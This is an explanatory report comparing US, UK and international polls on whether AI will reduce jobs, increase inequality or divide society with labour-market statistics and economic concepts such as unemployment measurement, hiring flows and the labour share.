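# What the public believes AI does to jobs, inequality and social cohesion, and how those beliefs compare with economic evidence

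## What people are asked about AI and what economists measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a person's judgement, such as writing, translating or reading a medical scan. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is a recent form of automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Generative AI has raised the fear that people will run out of work, as industrial robots did earlier. Pollsters have asked the public about that fear, and economists have searched employment records for signs that it is coming true.

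The share of US adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people. Yet the US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026).

### Twenty years against one week

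These figures do not yet contradict each other, because they cover different periods. In June 2026 Pew, a US polling organisation, asked respondents to think about the country "over the next 20 years", or up to 2046. The monthly unemployment rate comes from a household survey that generally refers to the calendar week containing the 12th, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for statistics on work and prices.

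A large loss of jobs to AI could continue for months without standing out in any single jobs report. Suppose that AI removed a tenth of all US jobs over twenty years, at an even pace. About 163.6 million people were at work in October 2026, so the loss would be about 16 million jobs, or 68,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only when it reaches about 122,000 in its count of payroll jobs, or about 650,000 in its household survey's measure of employment. The loss would be hard to miss over several years, though economists would still have to separate it from the effects of immigration, interest rates and other factors. It could also start slowly and speed up.

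The long horizon also makes the belief hard to test before 2046. Shorter forecasts are easier to disprove. For example, anyone who expected AI to cause mass unemployment in the United States by the end of 2026 was wrong.

Pew's question also differs from the unemployment rate in asking about cause. It asks what AI will "lead to", whereas the unemployment rate counts people who are out of work for any reason. Employment could grow for twenty years and still end up lower than it would have been without AI. A respondent who chose "fewer jobs" may have meant that, or may have meant that fewer people will be at work in 2046 than today. The possible answers (more jobs, fewer jobs, not much difference, not sure) don't distinguish between the two.

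People draw on different knowledge to answer questions about the present. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of Americans say key financial milestones are harder* (2026) reports that 64% of adults surveyed that May thought it harder for young people to find a job today than it was for their parents' generation, up from 39% in 2021. People can answer this from what they see around them, such as in their own families. However, the question is about the difficulty of finding a job, not the number of jobs, and it does not single out AI as the reason.

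### The country and oneself

Answers also depend on whether a pollster asks for a societal judgement, about what AI will do to jobs or life in the country as a whole, or a personal judgement, about what it will do to the respondent's own job. People tend to be more pessimistic about the country. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey about AI's general impact over the next twenty years. In it, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% a negative effect on themselves, while 16% expected a positive effect on society and 23% a positive effect on themselves. The question covered life in general, so it doesn't measure how people see their own jobs, but a similar gap can arise when they are asked about them.

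Such a gap is not in itself a mistake, because someone who expects AI to remove one job in ten can also expect to be among the nine in ten who keep theirs. But if a workforce expects one job in ten to go, and nearly everyone in it puts their own risk close to zero, many of them would seem to be wrong about something. Both beliefs could still be right if employers cut jobs by not replacing people who retire. The loss would then fall on people who have not yet started work, and a survey of workers would miss them.

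### Jobs, hiring and unemployment

Official statistics define work generously. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, a person is employed after as little as one hour of paid work in the survey week, and self-employment counts. To be unemployed, a person must have had no work that week, have been available for it, and have made at least one active effort to find it in the previous four weeks, such as sending an application. (People on temporary layoff who expect a recall need not have searched.) The labour force is the employed and the unemployed together, and the rate follows from it:

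unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

This formula can miss a good deal of hardship. A freelance illustrator whose commissions shrink from forty hours a week to five because clients have turned to image generators still counts as employed. She would not appear in the bureau's other monthly survey, which counts jobs on employers' payrolls and leaves out most self-employed people. If she lost her last client and stopped looking for new ones, she would drop out of the labour force and still not count as unemployed. In October 2026 some 6.0 million Americans outside the labour force wanted a job, including 448,000 "discouraged workers", who had given up looking because they believed there was nothing for them. The headline rate excludes discouraged workers and counts people who work part time because they cannot get full-time hours as employed, but the bureau also publishes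 broader measures that include both groups.

Unemployment can therefore fall without more people being at work, and something close to this happened in the year to November 2026. According to Carbonaro, the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, while Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by 1 million. Together, these figures imply that the number of people at work hardly changed. This estimate is rough because the bureau adds new population estimates to its figures every January, but it is a reason not to read the lower unemployment rate as a sign of plentiful new jobs.

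Employment and unemployment are stocks, measured at one point in time, while hiring and layoffs are flows, counted over a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines hires as all additions to a payroll during the month. Layoffs and discharges are departures the employer initiates, including dismissals for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs, and quits are voluntary departures other than retirements and transfers. Each rate is the monthly count divided by employment. In October 2026, the hiring rate was 3.4%, the layoff and discharge rate was 1%, and the quit rate was 2.1% (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*).

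Hiring can fall while unemployment stays the same. A firm with 100 employees might normally lose four people a month and hire four. If its staff grow cautious about changing jobs and only three leave, the firm hires three. It still employs 100 people and has laid nobody off, but outside applicants have a quarter fewer jobs to compete for. Whether unemployment rises depends on how many of them keep searching, since those who stay at university or give up looking don't count as unemployed.

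Unemployment also depends on the size of the workforce. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, estimate how many net new jobs the US economy needs each month to hold the unemployment rate constant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Welcome to the new zero*, reports their estimates as about 250,000 a month at the peak in 2023, roughly 10,000 by July 2025, and slightly below zero on average for the rest of that year, mainly because immigration had dropped. Other forecasters put the 2026 figure at 20,000 to 50,000. On any of these estimates, growth of 50,000 jobs a month would have raised unemployment at the 2023 peak but is enough to keep it from rising in 2026.

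The difference between hiring and layoffs matters for AI because a firm can automate by leaving posts empty. Displacement, the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks that people did, can therefore happen with few or no layoffs. News coverage tends to focus on AI-attributed layoffs, which are job cuts that the employer attributes to AI, whether or not AI was the cause. Official turnover figures do not count these layoffs separately.

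Economists usually look for displacement by comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Some researchers estimate potential exposure from descriptions of the work, while others measure observed exposure from records of what people use AI for. Some indices are less direct, such as one published in 2021 by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, which starts from the human abilities a job requires. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has used it to identify the most exposed tenth of sectors.

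High exposure to AI does not by itself mean job loss. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may lose work to the software or may take on clients who could not afford her before. Economists use exposure to compare groups. Atkinson and Yamco found in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that employment had fallen with exposure only among younger workers, and they inferred that the effect on total unemployment has been slight so far. Atkinson attributes the fall among under-25s to a low rate of finding jobs, not to layoffs. This pattern is a correlation across occupations and might have a cause other than AI, but it is also what one would expect if firms stopped recruiting beginners.

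### Output, income and trust

Productivity is output per hour of work, so it rises when AI lets an office do the same work in less time. The effect on jobs then depends on demand. If output per hour rises by 10% and customers buy 10% more, the firm needs as many hours of work as before. If they buy only 5% more, it needs about 4.5% fewer hours, and if lower prices lead them to buy 20% more, it needs about 9% more. A study that finds large productivity gains from AI therefore does not show whether jobs will disappear.

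The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers, as opposed to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Leaving some accounting details aside, it ties pay to productivity:

labour share = (hourly pay × hours worked) ÷ output = hourly pay ÷ productivity

Suppose an hour of work yields $100 of output and earns the worker $60, a labour share of 60%. If productivity then rises by 10% and pay by 5%, the worker earns more, $63 out of $110, but the labour share drops to about 57%. People who say that AI will mostly enrich owners can therefore be right even if those who say it will make workers poorer are wrong.

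Inequality can also refer to either wages or wealth. Wage inequality is the gap between high and low earners, which economists often measure by dividing the pay of someone nine-tenths of the way up the pay scale by the pay of someone one-tenth of the way up. Wealth inequality concerns what people own, such as houses, shares and businesses, minus what they owe. AI could reduce one while increasing the other. For example, a program that brought the weakest agents in a call centre up to the level of the best might narrow the differences in their pay, while its profits went to shareholders, who are already richer than most people. A poll respondent who says that a few will reap the gains from AI could mean either kind of inequality, or the labour share, without knowing any of these terms.

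Social cohesion means trust among people and in institutions, together with a willingness to take part in common life. It is harder to measure than employment, which can be checked against payroll data, and no agency publishes a monthly rate for it. Researchers mostly measure it through trust, satisfaction with democracy, participation (such as voting) and unrest. Because trust and satisfaction are themselves reported in surveys, opinions about cohesion can be checked largely against other opinions.

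### Four ways for a belief to track the evidence

Whether public beliefs match the economic evidence is therefore too vague a question to answer. Beliefs could match the evidence on how large an effect is, how it is changing, who it affects or what is being measured, and they might match well on some of these and badly on others. Later sections give the evidence on each.

Level refers to whether the loss people expect is about as large as the evidence suggests. Pew's 71% is a share of people and doesn't measure how many jobs they expect to be lost, so it includes both someone who expects a loss of 1% of jobs and someone who expects a loss of half. Comparing levels requires polls that ask people for a number, and an economic estimate that covers the same years and the same kind of loss.

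Trend refers to whether people change their minds when the data change, which they can do even if their estimate of the size is far off. It is hard to know which data should change their minds. Someone looking twenty years ahead has good reason to revise a forecast when AI systems improve, even if no payroll has changed yet. Rising worry while unemployment falls could therefore be an error or a sensible response to other news. Two polls nearly two years apart show only one change, and it is easy to find one statistic that fits it and another that does not.

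The question of distribution is whether the people who worry about AI are the ones it affects. Personal judgements, matched to a respondent's occupation or age, are the right evidence for this, while societal judgements can mislead. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 73% of adults under 30 expect fewer jobs, against 63% of those aged 65 and over. But a retired teacher with no job to lose can expect fewer jobs for the country, and so can a young electrician who feels secure at work.

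Finally, people may worry about one outcome when a different one is changing, which is a failure of object. Suppose someone fears a wave of layoffs in a country where firms have instead stopped hiring beginners. That person is wrong about the layoffs but still right that AI is taking work away from people. An economist who looked only at that country's unemployment rate could make the opposite mistake and conclude that nothing had happened.

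## Polls on whether AI will destroy or create jobs

Pollsters in three American polling series have asked adults at least twice since 2024 whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. In each series, at least 70% now say it will. But no more than about three in ten workers are worried that AI or other technology will make their own job obsolete.

### Three American series

Between Pew Research Center's two surveys, the share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%. The share expecting more jobs was 5% in both surveys. These are net changes, so some people may have stopped expecting fewer jobs.

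McClain and Park report that the share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose most among those under 30, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. It rose eight points among people aged 30 to 49, three among those aged 50 to 64 and five among those aged 65 and over. Young adults were more hopeful than the middle-aged in 2024, but not in 2026.

Quinnipiac University in Connecticut telephones a random sample of adults and asks whether advances in AI are likely to lead to fewer job opportunities, more, or not much difference, without specifying a time period. In its report *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of the 1,397 adults interviewed in March 2026 expected fewer opportunities, 7% expected more and 18% expected not much difference. In April 2025 the figures were 56%, 13% and 24%, so optimism fell in this series. The margin of error in 2026 was 3.3 points, too small for sampling to explain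 the 14-point rise in the share expecting fewer opportunities.

The polling company Gallup and Bentley University in Massachusetts ask Americans how AI will affect jobs over the next ten years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, the highest share in the series, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Opinion on whether AI does more harm than good is about where it was in 2023. The share who believe it does fell from 40% that year to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

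Polls differ on whether young adults are unusually pessimistic. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) expected fewer opportunities, ten points more than any older generation. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 75% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, nine points below people aged 45 to 59, and in Pew's survey young adults were about as pessimistic as everyone up to 64. Quinnipiac divides a fairly small sample among five generations, so its figure for the young is imprecise. Its wording may also matter, since someone looking for a first job could well take "opportunities" to mean vacancies rather than the total number of jobs. Pessimism among under-30s rose by similar amounts in the Pew and Gallup series, 12 points in one and 13 in the other.

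### What the wording does

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compared five US surveys about AI in general. All five used random samples and found more negative than positive views, but the size of the gap depended on which answers respondents could choose from.

Two of the five come close to a controlled comparison, because both ask whether AI does more harm or more good and they took place within two months of each other. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March 2026, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. Gallup's respondents in May could also say that AI does equal amounts of both. There 52% took the middle answer, 39% chose harm and only 9% chose good. The middle answer seems to have drawn more people away from "good" than from "harm". (Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup about society, which may account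 for some of the difference.)

Many Americans will apparently also pick a hopeful answer about AI and work if the only alternative is a bleak one. In June 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,533 people to choose between two descriptions of what AI would do, in a survey for the advocacy group Groundwork. In the survey, 67% chose the description that said AI makes the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, and 30% chose the one that said it frees up time from repetitive tasks (Ipsos, 2026). Far fewer people expect more jobs when pollsters offer a neutral answer, just 5% in Pew's poll and 7% in Quinnipiac's, although the Ipsos descriptions cover more than the number of jobs.

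The polls are less clear on how many pessimists choose a neutral answer when offered one. Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025) gave 1,542 adults only two statements to choose from in July 2025, and 67% said that AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates. Quinnipiac's poll three months earlier and Pew's in August 2024 both had a neutral option. Marist's figure was 11 points higher than Quinnipiac's but only three higher than Pew's. A majority expected job losses in all three polls.

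Pew also offers "not sure", which makes its headline figure lower than it would otherwise be. Among people who gave a definite answer in 2026, 83% expected fewer jobs. The same calculation for Quinnipiac, where 5% gave no answer, yields 74%. The two headline figures, 71% and 70%, look closer than the opinions behind them may be. (Leaving out the unsure assumes that they would have split like everyone else.)

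The period specified in a question appears to affect answers less than one might expect. Gallup's ten-year question produced a higher figure than Pew's twenty-year question, although job losses should be easier to believe in over the longer period. When Pew's "not sure" group is excluded, its figure is only four points higher than Gallup's. Ipsos iSay's *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (2026) reports that 67% of workers in an Ipsos survey expected AI to cause widespread job losses in their country during 2026. Many respondents may be saying that AI is bad for jobs without giving much thought to the date. If so, Pew's question is a weaker guide to what people expect by 2046 than one would assume from its wording.

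Some polls ask about concern rather than expectation, and people can worry about job losses without expecting them. New India Abroad's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports that 71% of respondents in August 2025 were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". In April 2025, a smaller share, 56%, told Quinnipiac they expected fewer job opportunities.

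In the 2025 polls, the pessimistic share ranged from 56% to 73% depending on the question. That 17-point spread is larger than the change between consecutive surveys in any of the three series. Comparing Quinnipiac's 56% in 2025 with Gallup's 79% in 2026 would suggest a rise of 23 points, but Quinnipiac's own series rose by 14 points and Gallup's by 6. Trends can therefore be read safely only within a series, and pessimism rose in all three.

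### Fears for one's own job since 2017

Gallup's question about workers' own jobs is older than ChatGPT and does not mention AI. Gallup asks workers whether they are worried about several things happening to them "personally, in the near future", including their job becoming obsolete because of technology (Gallup, 2023). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* reports that 27% of workers had this worry about technology in 2026, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026). Quinnipiac names AI and asks workers how concerned they are that it may make their job obsolete. Quinnipiac University (2026) gives the trend in their answers.

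| Year | Gallup: worried that technology will make own job obsolete | Quinnipiac University: very or somewhat concerned that AI will |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | not asked |
| 2018 | 15% | not asked |
| 2019 | 17% | not asked |
| 2021 | 15% | not asked |
| 2023 | 22% | 24% |
| 2025 | 20% | 21% |
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |

In the three years when both polls ran, results for questions about "technology" and "AI" were within three points of each other, so the late 2010s can serve as a rough baseline. People probably had different machines in mind, though. A worker asked about "technology" in 2017 may have thought of a robot or a self-service checkout, while one asked in 2026 may have thought of a chatbot. The Gallup series measures workers' fear of becoming obsolete, regardless of which machine they have in mind.

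The change after ChatGPT fits this reading. In reporting its 2023 poll, Gallup highlighted increased worry among workers with college degrees. They were still less worried than workers with no education beyond high school (20% against 32%), although the 32% is based on only 78 people.

The 2026 result also comes from a small sample: Gallup (2026) interviewed 507 workers that August. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is roughly six points, so the true rise could be slight or more than ten points. Quinnipiac found a nine-point rise over much the same period, which makes a substantial increase more likely.

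General pessimism about work does not seem to explain the longer-term rise in worry about obsolescence. Gallup also asks workers whether they fear a layoff, and that fear follows the economy. It rose from 15% in August 2008 to 31% a year later, during the financial crisis, and rose again to 27% in the summer of 2020, during the pandemic. But it was about the same in 2023 (20%) as in 2017 (19%), while worry about obsolescence rose from 13% to 22%.

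Fewer workers are worried when pollsters ask them for a forecast. In its workplace surveys, Gallup asks workers how likely it is that new technology, automation or AI will eliminate their job within five years. In February 2026, 18% thought this likely, up from 15% in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026). *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) reports that in most of these surveys only 3% or 4% of workers have called it very likely.

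### The gap between the country and oneself

In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked the same people about jobs in the country and about their own jobs. It found that 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities for people, but only 30% of all workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. These results cover only workers, so retired people and students don't account for the gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already reported that Americans expected job losses but that workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

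One explanation is that people are optimistic about themselves. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said of the 2026 poll that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. Psychologists have found such optimism about many other risks, but the polls only weakly support this explanation, because workers' answers about their own jobs, taken together, are not especially optimistic.

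Suppose that 4% of workers think the loss of their job within five years very likely and another 15% somewhat likely, which is close to what Gallup found in early 2026. If "very likely" means a chance of 80%, "somewhat likely" means 30%, and everyone else is perfectly safe, the expected loss is:

0.04 × 80% + 0.15 × 30% ≈ 8% of jobs

If "somewhat likely" means 60% and everyone else has a 5% risk, the result is about 16%. Either figure would be a very large loss over five years. Workers could still be too optimistic, but only if they expect the country as a whole to lose even more, and none of these polls measures that expectation.

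Another possibility is that people know which parts of their own job AI can't do, but judge other people's jobs from the news. If familiarity were reassuring, frequent AI users should be less worried than infrequent users, but Makridis found that people who use AI daily or several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who use it a few times a month or a year. Workers in occupations where generative AI can do more of the tasks are also more fearful.

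This is evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI reduces fear of it. Workers may still be judging their own risks correctly, since people use AI most where it is most useful, which may also be where it most threatens their jobs. Employees who strongly agreed that they felt respected, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were about six or seven percentage points less likely to report the fear. Respect does not change what the software can do, so some of the fear must reflect how people expect their employer to use it.

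The simplest explanation is that the personal question sets a higher threshold, since people can expect fewer jobs in the country without expecting to lose their own. Pew Research Center (2025) used a lower threshold, asking workers about their job opportunities. It reports that 32% thought AI would lead to fewer opportunities for them in the long run, about half the 64% of adults who expected fewer jobs in the country. A lawyer who expects to keep her job but to have fewer firms to move to could be among the 32%. The gap is 32 points, compared with about 40 in Quinnipiac's poll, though the figures come from separate surveys.

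Looser wording can make personal worry look much more common. YouGov (2026) found in May that 60% of adults under 30 were worried about AI replacing "jobs they rely on". That phrase could cover a parent's or partner's job as well as the respondent's own.

Different thresholds cannot fully explain why people are more optimistic about their own job than about the job market, however. In March and April 2025, Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether AI would make the job market better, worse or the same over the next five years, then asked about their own job with the same answer options and period. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that North Americans and Europeans were still more positive about their own job. Either self-optimism or better knowledge of their own job could explain the remaining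 gap. To separate the two, a pollster would have to ask people what percentage of jobs they expect to disappear and how likely theirs is to be among them, then compare their answers with actual job losses.

### Richer and poorer countries

Worldwide, workers' fears for their own jobs have been steadier than in the United States. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 11% thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, about a quarter thought it somewhat likely and 56% thought it not likely, almost the same as in 2024. FM Business Daily's *One in three workers expect AI to lead to the loss* reports that 36% thought it very or somewhat likely in an earlier wave covering 31 countries. The countries surveyed change slightly from year to year, but Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers the latest wave in 32 countries, also concludes that attitudes to AI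 have not shifted much since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived. The American increase in 2026 may therefore not be part of a worldwide trend.

People in some rich countries are less likely than the average respondent to expect AI to replace them at work. In New Zealand, 23% of workers expect AI to replace their job within five years, according to Ipsos. Worldwide, Ipsos' *AI Monitor* finds that more than one in three people at every income level are concerned about this. People in rich countries are gloomier about the job market but not always about their own position in it, so the gap between their expectations for the country and for themselves could be wider there.

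Opinion about whether AI will create or eliminate jobs is only loosely related to a country's wealth. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Mexico and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but so did more than 60% in Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich. In the United States and Canada, 67% and 68% expected it to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the chart printed with them shows answers to a different question, about whether AI policy should prioritize scientific progress or protecting industries.

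The payroll company ADP asked about job security more broadly in a survey of more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries in late summer 2025. Only 22% strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers around the world are scared*, blames AI. The figure can't show that, because the survey statement doesn't mention AI and workers may just as well have been thinking of a weak employer or a temporary contract. The 22% also excludes workers who agreed but not strongly, so it doesn't follow that the other 78% expect to lose their jobs.

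The share of workers in the ADP survey who felt their jobs were safe varied widely by country. It was 38% in Nigeria, 28% in the United States and 5% in Japan. GPA's *Workers worldwide are anxious about job security* (2026) adds 32% for Egypt and 9% for South Korea. ADP's *India Leads APAC in Job Security Confidence* (2026) gives 30% for India, and its *Only 22% of Workers Globally Feel Their Jobs Are Safe from Elimination* (2026) gives 15% for Singapore. Among workers who manage nobody, 18% felt safe, compared with 35% of top executives.

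Sampling could explain some of the contrast between richer and poorer countries. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population. Stanford HAI warns of this problem in another international survey, whose Nigerian respondents fitted that description. Such people may have better prospects than most of their compatriots. Roser left opt-in online panels out of his comparison because they can give badly wrong results even in a rich country. In one such US poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, and 3% agreed.

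People in some countries may also be more reluctant to "strongly" agree with anything. That might help explain why Japan and South Korea come last on job security among the countries named here, even though most people there reportedly expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. Taken at face value, their results are the reverse of the American pattern, since people are confident about jobs in the country as a whole but doubtful about their own.

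## Polls on who gains from AI and whether it divides society

People who expect AI to eliminate jobs don't necessarily expect it to make their country poorer. In 2026 polls, more Americans were positive than negative about AI's effect on economic growth, and most Britons thought wealthy investors and large companies would get most of the benefits. Pollsters have rarely asked whether AI will turn people against one another.

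These are three separate beliefs: that total wealth will grow, that it will be distributed less equally, and that people will become more hostile. A country could become richer and more unequal but stay peaceful, or it could have unrest over lost jobs without a rise in income inequality. Some poll questions combine two of these beliefs, so people who give the same answer may believe different things.

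### Growth without jobs

The best evidence that people expect AI to bring growth without jobs is an index that the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched in October 2026. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports its first results, from an online poll of more than 7,300 US adults. The index's six items cover AI's effects on economic growth, jobs, quality of life and society, and support for AI development and for new data centres. Each item's balance is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. Only growth had a positive balance, at +10. The balance on job creation was −30.4.

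These balances imply that at least 20% of people were more favourable about growth than about jobs, assuming that the same people answered both items. If a positive answer counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, the 40.4-point gap between the balances is an average difference of 0.404 per person. One person's answers can differ by at most 2, and 0.404 divided by 2 is about 20%. The true share could be much higher. This group is slightly broader than the people who expect growth without new jobs, whose share can't be worked out from the balances.

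The gap is better understood as one between output and employment. Berkowitz describes it as one between AI's collective and individual effects, but the number of jobs created is as much a collective outcome as growth is. The large sample leaves little random error, but it can't correct for differences between people who answer online polls and everyone else.

Optimism about growth also depends on the question asked. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in February about AI's overall effect on the economy, 45% expected it to be negative, 16% positive and 24% equally both. The balance was −29, compared with +10 on the Axios question. Both results could be right, because "the economy" can include jobs, pay and prices as well as output. Someone who expects higher output and mass unemployment could call the overall effect negative. Still, the belief that AI will increase total wealth has much weaker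 support in these polls than the belief that it will reduce the number of jobs.

### Who people expect to benefit

A UK survey covered the distribution of AI's benefits more directly. For King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers (decision-makers in businesses with at least 11 staff) in April 2026. Among the public, 65% predicted that AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly.

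This question presupposes that AI will bring benefits, so it measures beliefs about how they will be distributed, not about growth. It also doesn't measure whether people expect workers to become poorer. If AI added £10 to national income, a respondent who expected investors to gain £7 and workers £3 could give the same answer as one who expected investors to gain £12 and workers to lose £2.

In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, 28% thought it somewhat likely and 8% very likely. The question combined growth with distribution, so some of the 64% may have expected no gains at all, while others may have expected large gains for a few. "Everyone" is also a demanding standard, since one group of losers is enough to make the statement false.

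Even so, the answers were closely related to how people felt about AI in general. Of the 36% who thought it likely that everyone would gain from AI, 55% were optimistic about its long-term effects. These optimists were about 20% of the whole sample, and only 25% of the sample was optimistic at all, so few people were optimistic about AI without also expecting everyone to gain. However, the poll can't show which belief came first, and someone who dislikes AI may give a gloomy answer to any question about it.

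Many people also distrust the promise of shared gains as a political message. Gizmodo reports that in another US survey, the claim that AI will create "economic productivity that benefits everyone" had a net trust rating of −20.

Few of these polls mention inequality by name, but an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos did. It found that 54% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Seeing a high risk of something is weaker than expecting it, and the question did not distinguish wage inequality from wealth inequality.

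### Employers and the public in Britain

In the British survey, 57% of the public believed that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Employers were much more hopeful about the number of jobs, but only a little more hopeful about who would benefit. King's College London gives these results for the two groups:

| View | Public | Employers |
|---|---|---|
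| AI will create at least as many jobs as it displaces | 17% | 48% |
| AI will create twice as many jobs as it displaces by 2030 | 25% | 47% |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | 56% | 59% |
| AI is mainly replacing workers now | 32% | 12% |
| AI will mainly be replacing workers in five years | 47% | 23% |
| AI's benefits will go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies | 65% | 58% |
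| Excited about new job opportunities from AI | 28% | 69% |

Employers and the public differ by 31 points on whether AI will create at least as many jobs as it displaces, but by only seven points on who will benefit. Many employers therefore seem optimistic about employment but pessimistic about how the gains will be shared, which is a reason to treat the two as separate beliefs. Employers were also nearly as likely as workers to worry about the economic impact of AI job losses (64% against 69%).

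Employers may be more hopeful about jobs because of what they see in their own firms, where 86% reported that AI had improved productivity. They also have more to gain from cheaper work. But 22% said they had already done what the public fears, making roles redundant or reducing hiring because of AI. The share ranged from 9% of small employers to 29% of large ones. These figures don't show how many jobs were involved, and they rely on employers' own accounts of the cause.

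Two of the statements in the table come from well-known predictions, and the answers to them deserve less weight. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The World Economic Forum, an international organisation known for its Davos meetings, predicted that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaces. More of the public agreed with the forum's prediction (25%) than thought that AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates (17%), though the first view implies the second. The forum's prediction covers the whole world, which might explain some of the difference. Some people also probably agreed with a confident statement because the survey presented it to them.

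The public's fears don't seem to come from overestimating how much work AI can do. The public's median guess was that 35% of UK workers are in jobs that AI could perform or enhance, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 70%. Few people blame AI alone for the fall in entry-level vacancies since 2022. Nearly half (48%) knew about the fall, but only 10% of the public named AI as the main cause, while 31% chose a combination of causes.

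Like Americans in earlier polls, British workers were less worried about their own jobs than about the economy. A majority (55%) were not worried about AI replacing them, while 38% were, including 16% who were very worried. Graduates were more likely to be worried than non-graduates (45% against 34%). Half the public thought that widespread job losses from AI would do more economic damage than an ordinary recession, because AI would keep advancing and eliminate more jobs before those affected had recovered.

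### Retraining, taxes and higher pay

Majorities in Britain supported measures to spread the gains from AI or help those who lose their jobs. Among the public, 53% backed government-guaranteed retraining for workers displaced by AI, and the same share backed funding retraining through a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. Employers were the group most opposed to the tax, at 43%, though a majority still supported it. Among workers, 58% thought they should benefit from productivity gains through higher wages. The same share of employers agreed in principle, while 36% said companies should be free to keep the money.

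AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 US adults in September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten thought the government should make protecting US workers a high priority in its approach to AI, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that most adults also gave high importance to economic growth, but only about half did so for technological innovation. Support for both growth and worker protection is consistent with a belief that AI could make the country richer at workers' expense, but both goals could equally be popular whatever people think of AI.

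### Party, income and age

American Democrats and Republicans differ more about inequality than about most other risks of AI. In the poll that ABC News reported, 66% of Democrats saw a high risk of AI increasing inequality, compared with 57% of independents and 36% of Republicans. The 30-point gap between the parties is about twice the gap on human extinction (16 points) or on people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (13 points). Democrats' general wariness of AI can therefore explain only part of the gap on inequality.

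Much of the rest probably has little to do with AI. In January 2026, YouGov found that 80% of Americans considered the gap between rich and poor a very big or somewhat big problem, and that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it very big. A voter who already thinks the economy favours the rich may expect any new technology to do the same. In May, majorities in both parties told YouGov it was unlikely that everyone would gain from AI, although fewer Republicans (31%) than Democrats (48%) thought it very unlikely.

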